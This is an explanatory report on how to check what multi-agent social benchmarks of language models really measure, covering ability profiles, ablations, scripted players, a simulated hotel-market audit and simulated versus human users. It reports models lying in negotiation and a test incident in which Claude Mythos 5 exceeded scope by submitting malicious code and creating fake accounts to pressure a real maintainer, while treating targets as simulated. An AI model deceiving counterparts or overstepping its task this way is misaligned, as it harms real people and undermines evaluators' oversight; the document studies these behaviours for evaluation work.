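A profile can also include conduct that the score doesn't penalise. According to PieArena's language model judges, Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of 39.9% and Grok 4 at 11.3%. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, so a company that chose its negotiator by share alone might pick one that lies to its customers.

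## Finding out which abilities the scores reflect

Even when an agent comes first under every ranking method, the rankings don't show what it did well. A high score in a test of cooperation might come from skilful persuasion, or just from always replying in the right format. Benchmark builders can examine such explanations using existing scores, simple players, other benchmarks and new runs that change one thing at a time.

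### Tags that predict low scores

After the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues estimated how each of their ability tags affected scores. They used beta regression, which suits scores between 0 and 1, and let the effect of a tag differ from agent to agent. Five tags each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points:

| Tag | What the agent has to do | Environments with the tag |
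|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convince others through reasoned dialogue | All except Haggling |
| Negotiation | Get the best outcome for itself by communicating | Haggling, State Formation |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Recognise and punish uncooperative actions | Reality Show, Labour Collective Action |
| Convention following | Adopt norms that the group shares | Reality Show |
| Coordination | Align its choices with those of others | Pub Coordination |

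Smith and colleagues, who had chosen the tags in advance, regard this pattern as what a working benchmark of cooperation should produce.

A tag can predict low scores even if the ability it names isn't the cause. Haggling is the only environment without the persuasion tag, so the tag's effect is hard to separate from any other difference between Haggling and the rest. Suppose the average score were 0.55 in Haggling and 0.40 in the other environments. The need for persuasion would then seem to lower scores by 0.15. But the same gap could arise because Haggling's conversations about fruit are shorter and a small model loses track of them less often, or because the theoretical maximum is easier to approach in Haggling, which would raise all the rescaled scores there.

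Five environments give at most five combinations of tags, too few to separate the effects of eight tags without further assumptions. Three of the tags occur only in the pub environment, but Smith and colleagues name just one of them, coordination, among the five tags they associate with lower scores. They may therefore have tagged individual scenarios more finely than their published table shows.

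### How the ability profiles work

The contest's ability profiles use the same tags to describe individual agents. The method, called Measurement Layouts, treats each tag, environment and role as a demand on the agent and infers from the agent's scores how well the agent copes with each one.

Suppose two agents both score 0.60 in scenarios without persuasion, but in scenarios with persuasion one scores 0.58 and the other 0.40. The method estimates a higher persuasion ability for the first agent, with an uncertainty range. The estimate doesn't take into account what either agent wrote, so "persuasion ability" here means doing well in scenarios tagged for persuasion.

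By this measure, persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues checked the profiles by predicting scores they had kept out of the fitting. They measured success with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

An R² of 0 means the profile predicts no better than the mean score does, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. They published profiles only for agents with an R² of at least 0.35. This is sensible, but it leaves out the agents whose scores the tags explain badly. For some agents, every prediction method they tried did worse than guessing the agent's average score from the training data.

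They also kept only the tags that correlated negatively with scores. Each remaining tag was therefore chosen because it marks difficulty, so the profiles aren't independent evidence that it does.

The predictions don't show that their accuracy comes from the tags either, because the profiles also include the environment and the role. XGBoost, a general prediction method that doesn't model abilities, predicted the scores better. A stricter test would fit the profiles on four environments and predict scores in the fifth. If an agent's persuasion ability, estimated from the strike and pub environments, predicted how well it did with the village elders, that would be a good reason to call the ability persuasion.

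### Removing the discussion from a game

Designers can get better evidence by changing how much a scenario requires one ability and keeping the rest of the scenario the same. For example, He and colleagues removed the discussion phase from four SocialGym games but kept the same models, seats, roles and starting deals.

In Werewolves, one villager, the Seer, secretly inspects players and can share the results in the discussion. The researchers also tried a version in which each player wrote down its reasoning privately instead of talking:

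| Version | Games won by the werewolves | Games won by GPT-5-mini's villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 56% | 96% |
| Private reasoning | 69% | 22% |
| Neither | 73% | 30% |

A model also works through the evidence when it writes a message to others, so the private version is a useful control. Private reasoning recovered little of the villagers' loss, so the villagers must have benefited mainly from what the players told each other. Without discussion, the gap between the best and worst models' ratings in this game shrank from 725 to 232 points.

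This is much stronger evidence about Werewolves than a tag effect would be. It still doesn't isolate persuasion, because an inspection result is useful even if the Seer presents it badly. Without discussion, the Seer voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. Comparing free discussion with a version where the Seer can only announce its results in a fixed format would show how much the rest of the conversation adds.

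The effect also depends on the game. In Resistance, removing discussion raised the spies' win rate only from 59% to 70%, because players could still learn from votes and mission results.

### What simple players reveal

The contest's average score of 0.426 is hard to interpret alone, because the theoretical maximum of 1 may be out of reach. If a seller gets 1 only by taking the whole surplus, an even split scores 0.5. Average scores also varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one.

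Only five entries clearly beat the "rational agent" baseline, although many had extra modules for social reasoning. J7_se7en, which used layered self-questioning about emotions, social standing and group dynamics, came last of the 26 agents by Elo. So a module named after a social ability did not necessarily give an agent that ability, at least with the small model that every entry used.

The scores may also reflect caution. According to their developers, three of the top six entries in the main evaluation were designed to avoid losses or risks, which may have helped because some background players were uncooperative. The evidence is weak, since another entry with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th, and such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results. The organisers could test this explanation by adding a scripted player that turns down every risky offer. If that player also beat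 the baseline, the scores would reflect caution as well as cooperation.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) used scripted players this way in the simulated hotel market, and also checked whether its sellers responded to a stronger profit incentive.

He and colleagues added a player to SocialGym that chose its moves at random. The last column below converts the median model's lead into its expected share of wins against that player, with a tie counting as half a win:

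| Game family | Lead of the median model (Elo points) | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 205 | 76% |
| Social strategy | 121 | 67% |
| Economic | 99 | 64% |
| Bluffing | 32 | 55% |
| Normal-form | 10 | 51% |

A typical model hardly beats random play in the normal-form games, the family that includes the prisoner's dilemma. This is partly because Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular option, leave little room for skill. In either game, no strategy does better than chance if everyone else plays randomly. But Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-3B were rated 97 and 68 points below the random player in this family, so the games do reveal some bad habits. A low normal-form rating is therefore better evidence of a weakness than a middling one is of strategic ability.

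### Comparing the scores with other benchmarks

If a benchmark measures social reasoning, its scores should agree with other tests of social reasoning, and agree less with tests of something else. He and colleagues compared SocialGym's ratings with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and with two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. These are ToMBench and FANToM, which ask multiple-choice questions about characters in stories and conversations. The table gives rank correlations across the ten models:

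| SocialGym rating | MMLU-Pro | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Normal-form games | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | about 0 | 0.41 |

The overall rating correlates slightly more with theory of mind (0.89) than with general knowledge (0.79), but ten models are too few to establish that difference. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.97 for theory of mind and from 0.30 to 0.95 for general knowledge.

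The ten models are also less independent than they look. Three come from OpenAI, three are Gemma models and four are Qwen models, and models from one company probably share much of their training. They range from an open model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini. Across such a range, scores on any two tests that favor stronger models will correlate, just as height and spelling ability do among schoolchildren of different ages.

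Comparing children of the same age would remove most of that correlation. The statistical equivalent is a partial correlation, which estimates how x and y are related once a third variable, z, is held constant:

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the overall SocialGym rating, y is ToMBench and z is MMLU-Pro. The scores that He and colleagues publish give a correlation of 0.83 between ToMBench and MMLU-Pro, so

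(0.89 − 0.79 × 0.83) / √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.69

Swapping the roles of the two tests gives only 0.20. This suggests that SocialGym has more in common with theory of mind than general capability alone would explain. But the 95% interval for the 0.69 runs from about 0 to 0.93, so testing another ten models could easily change the result.

The lack of correlation between the economic games and general knowledge is even less certain, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.61. This family has only two competitive games, Bargaining and a card-trading game called Bohnanza. Together they separate GPT-5-mini from the other nine models but don't reliably separate any of those nine from each other. The correlation therefore depends heavily on an unreliable ordering of those nine. He and colleagues ranked the models on random halves of the data and estimated the reliability of the economic ranking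 at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the hidden-role games. They could learn more by adding economic games than by replaying these two.

Measures of more specific behaviour give clearer results. He and colleagues measured how often models kept the secret word out of their clues in Chameleon, and how often they avoided naming the secret location in Spyfall. These rates correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, and at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model recognises when sharing private information is inappropriate. Their correlations with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, were only 0.34 to 0.51. This pattern is consistent with the two rates reflecting discretion more than general knowledge, although these correlations are also imprecise because they come from only ten models.

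A second privacy test, ConfAIde, seemed to contradict this, with correlations of −0.32 for Chameleon and 0.09 for Spyfall. It counted a leak whenever an answer named the person whose secret was at stake, even if the model named them only to explain how it was protecting them. When He and colleagues scored only the reply that the model proposed to send, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73. The correction is reasonable, but they made it after seeing an unwelcome result. A team that checks an outside test for flaws when it disagrees with their benchmark should check the tests that agree just as carefully.

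*Social Arena*, in which people compared single replies by 15 models, seems to suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely separate from problem-solving, because some models with similar scores on science and coding tests were far apart on their leaderboard. For example, GLM-5 was well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The two findings are compatible. Large differences in general capability can explain much of the ranking in a group that includes very small models, while two similarly capable models can still differ in social skill. Even in *Social Arena*, the smaller models came last. A few pairs of models are therefore not enough to conclude that social skill and general capability are "largely separate".

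### Differences between games and roles

None of SocialGym's models leads in every game. If the scores reflected a single social ability, the rankings should be roughly the same across games. Gemma3-4B ranks third in the bluffing games, while the much larger Gemma3-27B comes last. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, comes first in Sheriff of Nottingham, the Minority Game and Insider.

Qwen3-1.7B's success in the game Insider shows that a model can get a high rating for catching the Insider because it is bad at guessing words. The players try to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, but one of them, the Insider, already knows the word and has to steer the group towards it without being noticed. Qwen3-1.7B's ordinary players ask such poor questions that only 16% get a "yes", compared with 39% to 71% for the other models. The Insider often has to name the word, and so gives itself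 away. In games where the group finds the word, Qwen3-1.7B's players catch the Insider 76% of the time. GPT-5-mini's players catch it only 26% of the time, because they have worked out the word together.

Roles within a game also call for different abilities. Across ten models and six hidden-role games, a model's ratings in the two roles differed by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 cases. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini is much better at looking for spies than at being one, while Qwen2.5-3B is rated 447 points higher as a spy than in the other role. GPT-5-mini does well against spies partly because it keeps them off its missions. Only 43% of the teams it proposed included a spy, compared with 79% of teams chosen at random.

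Some of these gaps between roles come from the rules. In Chameleon, the player who doesn't know the secret word has a 200-point advantage even if everyone moves at random. All ten models have higher ratings in that role, but this is poor evidence that they deceive better than they detect deception. Resistance is balanced under random play, so the gaps there reflect the models. Designers should subtract the random-play gap before interpreting a difference between roles.

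### Format errors, misread goals and familiar games

An agent can also lose points because it doesn't follow the instructions. In SocialGym, the software couldn't use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written and 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Most of these replies were in the game Bohnanza, and without that game the range was 0.05% to 5.9%. These errors lower a model's rating as if it had played badly. Recalculating the ranking without the affected games, or with a simpler reply format, would show how much the errors affect it.

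The contest has a similar problem, because teams needed reliable software as well as good ideas about cooperation. Smith and colleagues surveyed the teams and found that those who rated themselves higher in programming tended to rank better (a correlation of 0.81), as did those who rated themselves higher in working with open-source code (0.95). Teams that rated their knowledge of game theory higher tended to rank slightly worse. Only 20 teams answered, and 0.95 is suspiciously high for a self-rating, but the results are a reason to check how many points entries lost to faulty code.

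A model may also follow the format perfectly but pursue a different goal from the one being scored. In SocialGym's Bargaining, two players repeatedly split ten tokens, and the player who ends up with more wins. Accepting three tokens is better than nothing if the aim is to collect tokens, but it gives the other player seven. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Designers could ask each model before the game what counts as winning, or state the goal in two ways and see whether its choices change.

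Even the leaks in Chameleon have more than one explanation. The rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, but the prompt doesn't warn the others that the Chameleon can read their messages. Some models may not have inferred this, while others may have inferred it and still revealed too much. Stating it explicitly in the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

Familiarity with a game is harder to rule out. Werewolves and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many books and websites, so a model may know good strategies without being able to work them out. The contest's Reality Show environment includes the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, three of the best-known games in game theory.

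One of SocialGym's experiments suggests that some of what models learn is specific to a game. GPT-5-mini played ten practice games against itself, wrote a strategy guide based on them and played with the guide in its prompt. Guides based on the same game raised its rating by 51 points on average, with a 95% interval from 16 to 90. Most of the gain came from Werewolves, where its win rate as a werewolf rose from 37% to 67%. Guides based only on other games changed its rating by −13 points, with an interval from −51 to 24. The lessons may have been too specific, or GPT-5-mini may be bad at writing general advice, so this isn't direct evidence about what it retained from training.

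SocialGym changes a few rules of its published games, but He and colleagues don't compare these versions with the originals. A proper check would have two parts:

- **Rename the game and keep its rules.** Werewolves could become a bakery in which two workers secretly spoil the bread. If a model does worse, it was relying partly on the name or the familiar story.
- **Keep the name and change a rule that matters.** In a version of the Minority Game where the more popular option wins, a model that keeps looking for the less popular one is probably repeating what it has read.

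A new story can affect behaviour for other reasons, so designers should write several and look for a drop that occurs in all of them.

### When a model recognises the test

Models may behave differently if they realise they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies whether AI systems try to sabotage their users' work. It describes this "evaluation awareness" as an important limitation of its findings because it can make them unreliable.

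In a social simulation, recognising the test could distort the results in either direction. An agent might keep its promises because it infers that someone may be grading it, or cheat a merchant because it infers that the merchant isn't real. Merchants in Concordia are indeed fictional, and a character called Maeve Parsnipvale in a town called Fruitville is a strong hint of that. One of the contest's entries instructed its model to view every scenario as a narrative.

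An incident in July 2026 suggests that an agent that cheats simulated people may also act against real ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

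*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

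The lesson from this security test also applies to social benchmarks. If an agent writes "this is only a simulation" before it breaks a promise, the designers can't conclude that it would keep its promises to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI about whether newer models behaved better in this investigation because of better training or because they were more aware of the test. The same question would arise if a new model kept more of its promises than the previous one in a benchmark of cooperation.

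Cobben and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning for mentions of a test. Designers can also ask models directly to tell simulated material from real material, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did with simulated and real deployments in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when prompted, not whether it does so unprompted and acts on it.

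For a ranking, whether agents recognise a test matters less than how recognising it changes their behaviour. A team could run the fruit market in three versions: one as it is, one with ordinary names and realistic emails, and one in which the prompt states that everyone else is simulated. The payoffs and the other agents' strategies would stay the same. If agents break more promises in the third version, their conduct depends on whether they think the others are real. If the agents' ranking also changes, the team should base its claims about cooperation on the realistic version and report how many agents still identified it as a test.

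## Auditing a result step by step: guardrails in a simulated hotel market

Zhu and Chang ran several of these checks on one of their own results. In their simulation of hotel bookings between language model agents, two marketplace rules, or guardrails, seemed to make guests and hotels much better off overall. Most of the evidence for this failed the checks.

### The guests, the hotel and the two rules

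Each simulated guest has a private profile that states how much it values each part of a stay, such as breakfast, a view, a quiet room and free cancellation. The profile also states what the guest can't do without, the most it will pay, how urgently it needs a room and how good its alternative is. The hotel's agent asks questions for two rounds and then makes an offer. Under a fixed rule, the guest accepts the version of the offer that is best for it, provided that version is at least as good as its alternative.

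The information rule blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives, but the hotel can still ask what the guest needs. The conduct rule limits the basic package to essentials, so the guest can decline everything else.

Zhu and Chang compared bookings with no rules, with each rule alone and with both. They used 30 guest profiles and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters). The same model played both the guest and the hotel.

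### One booking in numbers

The scoring uses the values in the profiles, so an agent can't improve its score by lying about what it wants. If S is the set of things the guest buys and p is the price, then

buyer surplus = V(S) − p − o

seller profit = p − C(S)

welfare = V(S) − C(S) − o

where V is the value to the guest, C is the cost to the hotel and o is the value of the guest's alternative. Welfare is the sum of buyer surplus and seller profit. All three are zero if there is no deal.

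In this made-up booking, the guest's alternative is worth 20. The room is worth 200 to the guest and costs the hotel 90. Breakfast is worth 30 and costs 12, while the view is worth 10 and costs 25.

| Offer | Price | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and breakfast | 180 | 30 | 78 | 108 |
| Room and breakfast | 210 | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Room, breakfast and view | 200 | 20 | 73 | 93 |
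| No deal | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the price from 180 to 210 moves 30 from the guest to the hotel and leaves welfare the same. Welfare changes only if the guest buys something different or doesn't book at all. Adding the view lowers welfare by 15 because the view costs the hotel more than it is worth to this guest. The highest possible welfare here, called the first best, is 108.

### The offer format

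In the first version of the study, the two rules together raised average welfare by 87.4 with the smallest model, 35.0 with the middle one and 28.8 with the largest. But the offer format also changed. Without the rules, the hotel could offer only one complete package, which the guest had to accept or refuse. With them, it offered a basic package plus extras, and the guest got the best combination.

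Whether the guest accepts an offer can depend solely on its format. Suppose the hotel in the example wants 205 for the room and breakfast and another 20 for the view. As a single package at 225, the offer leaves the guest 5 worse off than the alternative, so the guest refuses and welfare is zero. If the view is optional, the guest declines it, books the rest and gains 5, and welfare is 108.

Zhu and Chang ran the study again with the same format and the same acceptance rule in every condition:

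| Model size | Gain in first version | Gain with one format | 95% interval with one format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The format seems to account for most of the gain with the smallest model, but the largest model's gain changed by only 5, which could easily be chance. The first version couldn't show whether the rules added anything to the effect of offering menus. One could argue that it tested a stronger form of the conduct rule, because optional extras are what the rule is for. A platform that replaced fixed packages with menus might see a large gain, but that gain would come from the menus.

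Results in other simulated markets depend on the trading rules too. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of rules. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible surplus when a central mechanism matched sealed bids, and 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100% with central matching but 35.2% in a continuous auction, so changing the rules could also change which model looks best.

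In the 14-billion model, where a gain remained, the information rule alone lowered welfare by 3.5 and the conduct rule alone lowered it by 8.4, but together they raised it by 23.8. The two smaller models showed almost no such interaction. About 77% of the larger model's gain came from additional bookings, which rose from 23 to 27 among the 30 guests (from 77% to 90%). Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on a net change of four bookings.

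### Repeating the four largest gains

Zhu and Chang then took the four guests with the largest gains in the 14-billion run and repeated their conversations three times with both rules and three times without. The original gains were 251, 191, 270 and 204 (mean 229). Averaged over the repeats, the gains were 83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135 (mean 37.6, 95% interval −34.2 to 109.3).

Some of this fall is expected, because the largest of 30 noisy results are usually partly due to luck (the winner's curse). But the four guests matter a great deal to the total, because their original gains add up to 916, while the gains of all 30 add up to only about 714. The other 26 therefore lost about 8 each on average, counting the hotel's profit as well as their own surplus. Replacing only the four largest gains with their new values would be unfair, since the largest losses would probably shrink too.

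The repeats varied widely even though the temperature was only 0.2. Differences between repeats of the same conversation accounted for 49.9% of the variation in these 24 results, compared with 4.9% for the presence of the rules.

Zhu and Chang correctly counted each guest, rather than each repeat, as one observation. An exact test on the four averages gave p = 0.50. This is very weak evidence against the rules, since four pairs can't produce a two-sided p below 0.125 even if all four differences have the same sign. They estimated that the test could reliably detect only effects of about 181 or more.

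A better test would use more guests, chosen in advance. Judging by the width of the interval for the 14-billion-parameter model, detecting a true gain of 23.8 with 80% probability would take roughly 90 guests, three times as many as in the study.

### Did the hotel try to make a profit?

The rules are meant to restrain a hotel that uses what it learns to charge more, or that pushes guests into buying things they don't want. If the agent playing the hotel doesn't pursue profit, the simulation can't show what the rules would do to a hotel that does. Zhu and Chang tested this with an incentive manipulation check, in which researchers strengthen an agent's stated incentive and see whether its behaviour follows. They gave the 14-billion model three different instructions, with three guests and two conversations per guest:

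| Instruction to the hotel | Seller profit | Questions aimed at extracting more money, per conversation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the rules of the platform | 25.8 | 0.17 | 92.2 |
| Act in your own interest (the default) | 57.5 | 0.17 | 103.2 |
| Press harder for profit | 33.8 | 0.83 | 94.7 |

The hotel asked more intrusive questions when told to press harder, but it earned much less than with the default instruction. There were only six conversations per instruction, so this may be due to chance.

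It could also be a real effect, because agents that bargain too hard can earn less. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.4 traders to maximise profit in an auction where six trades per round would have been best. The traders held out for better prices and averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini made 5.5 to 6.2 trades and realised more of the possible gains.

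This explanation doesn't fit the hotel very well, though. Subtracting profit from welfare gives the guests' surplus, which rose from 45.7 with the default instruction to 60.9 with the stronger one. If the hotel had lost bookings by asking too much, the guests' surplus should have fallen too. It seems more likely that the hotel gathered information but didn't use it to set prices, or that three guests were too few to show anything.

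Profit alone can also be a misleading check in larger studies. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 sell expert services, where the buyer can't tell how much work is necessary, as with car repairs. Sellers with a selfish objective or no stated objective tried to cheat their customers. Sellers told to care only about fairness rarely did too little work, yet they earned the most in repeated markets where customers could verify the work. The instruction changed behaviour, but a researcher who looked only at profit might have concluded that the selfish sellers weren't trying.

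How researchers express an incentive may also matter. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Restating a goal as an incentive in the prompt changed manipulation little. In a bargaining game whose payoffs penalized lying, a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it in five models, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly reacted. The stated and built-in incentives were tested in different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how the incentive was expressed, but Llama's result shows why each model needs to be checked separately.

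A better check would change the hotel's costs instead of the tone of the instructions. If the cost of breakfast to the hotel rose to 40 while its value to the guest stayed at 30, a profit-seeking hotel should stop including it.

An agent can also take over its partner's role. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), customer and seller agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Depending on the model and the setting, this happened in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, for example when a customer agent started proposing packages as if it were the hotel. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so completion rates would not have revealed the problem. It usually appeared after seven or more turns, which makes it less likely in Zhu and Chang's short conversations, but reading some transcripts would show whether it occurred there.

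### Hotels that follow a script

Zhu and Chang also replaced the hotel's model with two simple programs and ran them on 60 guest profiles. The programs serve as positive controls. Their behaviour is known in advance, so researchers can check whether the measurements respond as they should.

One program always made the most profitable offer. In the made-up booking, it would sell the room and breakfast for 210 and earn 108. If it added the view, it could charge 220 but would earn only 93. Without the rules, this program left the guests no surplus but achieved 100% of the first best.

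The other program forced up to two extras into the package even though they cost more than they were worth to the guest. The table shows what changed when both rules applied:

| Scripted hotel | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras on guests | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The guests gained the same amount with both programs because the rules forced both into the same outcomes, but welfare fell with one and rose with the other. Measuring only the guests' gains would have made the rules look successful in both markets. Whether the rules raise welfare depends on what the hotel does when unrestrained, so they may not raise it even when the hotel clearly pursues profit.

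The programs don't show how real hotels or language models behave. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes its own scripted policies as "a known-answer test of the metrics, not evidence about agents", and these results should be read the same way.

Such tests are most useful before the main study. Before testing any models, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, checked that a program with the right answers beat a sensible one, and that the sensible one beat a naive one. It also checked that deliberately biased programs failed where they should.

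A high score from a script can also reveal flaws in a benchmark. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own data-collection benchmark, on which a script without a language model had scored 96.8 and two leading models 97.5. They found that the scaffold made all the important decisions and that the scorer gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

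### The contract and its verdicts

Zhu and Chang turned their checks into a four-part "contract" that a study should meet before anyone draws conclusions about a policy from it:

| Requirement | What it means | Verdict on the hotel study |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | Agents respond to the goals that the study gives them | Inconclusive |
| Protocol isolation | Only the policy differs between conditions | First version invalid, second version passes |
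| Stochastic stability | The effect is larger than the variation between repeats | Inconclusive |
| Complete accounting | The study reports completed deals, buyer surplus, seller profit and welfare together | Passes |

"Invalid" means a known flaw rules out the conclusion. The first version is invalid because nobody can separate the effect of the rules from that of the offer format, however many guests take part. "Inconclusive" means the question makes sense but the evidence is too thin to answer it. Neither verdict means the rules don't work. Passing one part can't make up for failing another.

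The stability requirement needs care when the true effect is close to zero, because the effect will then never exceed the noise. To conclude that a rule makes no practical difference, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter.

A flawed study may still support a smaller claim. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give each benchmark a "validity card" that states the strongest claim its design allows. For example, if the scaffold makes decisions that the benchmark credits to the model, the score measures only the model and scaffold together. Similarly, the first hotel result could still describe what happened when the rules and the new offer format were introduced together.

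The audit itself used only models from one family, all small by 2026 standards and compressed to 4 bits, so a current model might pass the incentive check easily. The same model played both the guest and the hotel, which may have made them unusually accommodating. An easy next step would be to test hotels and guests from different model families. Two rounds of questions may also give the hotel too little chance to exploit a guest, in which case there would be no exploitation for the information rule to prevent. Finally, 43 of the 60 guests had an alternative with a negative value, which made them easier to please than many real customers.

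The evidence against the first version is still strong, because the difference in format is part of the design and doesn't depend on the number of guests. The evidence that the remaining gain is unstable is weaker, because it comes from four guests whom the researchers chose for their extreme results.

### The order of checks for other studies

A reader can apply the same checks to any published simulation, starting with those that need only the paper and its code:

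1. Identify the claim. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks if a simulation only suggests a hypothesis, stronger ones if it is supposed to explain why something happens, and the strongest if it supports a policy.
2. Compare the prompts, formats and code in the two conditions. If something other than the policy differs and could affect the result, the claim about the policy is invalid.
3. Look for the gains and losses of everyone involved, along with the number of completed deals. A gain for one side may be a loss for the other.
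4. Look for scripted players with known behaviour. If the score can't tell a good script from a bad one, it can't be trusted to rank language models.
5. Check whether the agents pursued their stated goals, using their choices as well as their profits, and read a few transcripts.
6. Count the independent cases, find out whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results, and compare the interval with the smallest effect that would matter.

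New runs come last because they cost the most, and they can't repair a comparison that changed the offer format along with the rules.

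## Testing whether results carry over to people and to deployed agents

Even if the simulated hotel market had met every requirement in Zhu and Chang's contract, it would have shown only how one language model treats another. A hotel chain that wants to know whether the rules would help human guests needs different evidence from a company that wants to know how its booking agent would fare against the hotels' agents. A language model can only imitate a human guest, possibly poorly, but the booking agents that hotels deal with may be language models like the simulated ones.

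### Simulated customers and human ones

The most direct comparisons with people use τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. A language model, called the simulated user, plays a customer with private instructions, such as to return part of an order. The agent has to follow the company's policy and change the right database entries, and code checks the result. Researchers can replace the simulated user with a person without changing the rest of the test.

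Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent and using the same 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference of 8.9 points is about three times its standard error.

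They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The researchers had sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded in five trial runs with a simulated customer, from never to always, and picked three tasks at each level. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the average hides larger differences between tasks. Seshadri and colleagues measured these with

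E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, E was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations about the hardest tasks, which it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% where the simulated rate was 60%.

The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the gap at the hardest level. A task that fails all five attempts will sometimes succeed on a sixth. If all true success rates were equally common to begin with, the expected rate for such a task would be 1/7, or 14%, so the simulation may have been off by about 17 points at that level instead of 31. The same correction hardly changes the 60% level, but each level contains only three tasks.

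Simulated customers were a better guide to some people than to others:

| Participants | Success rate with people | E (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer could not have detected the dialect difference.

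Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison on all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate when they played the customer, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the human ones, as GPT-4o's messages illustrate:

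| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
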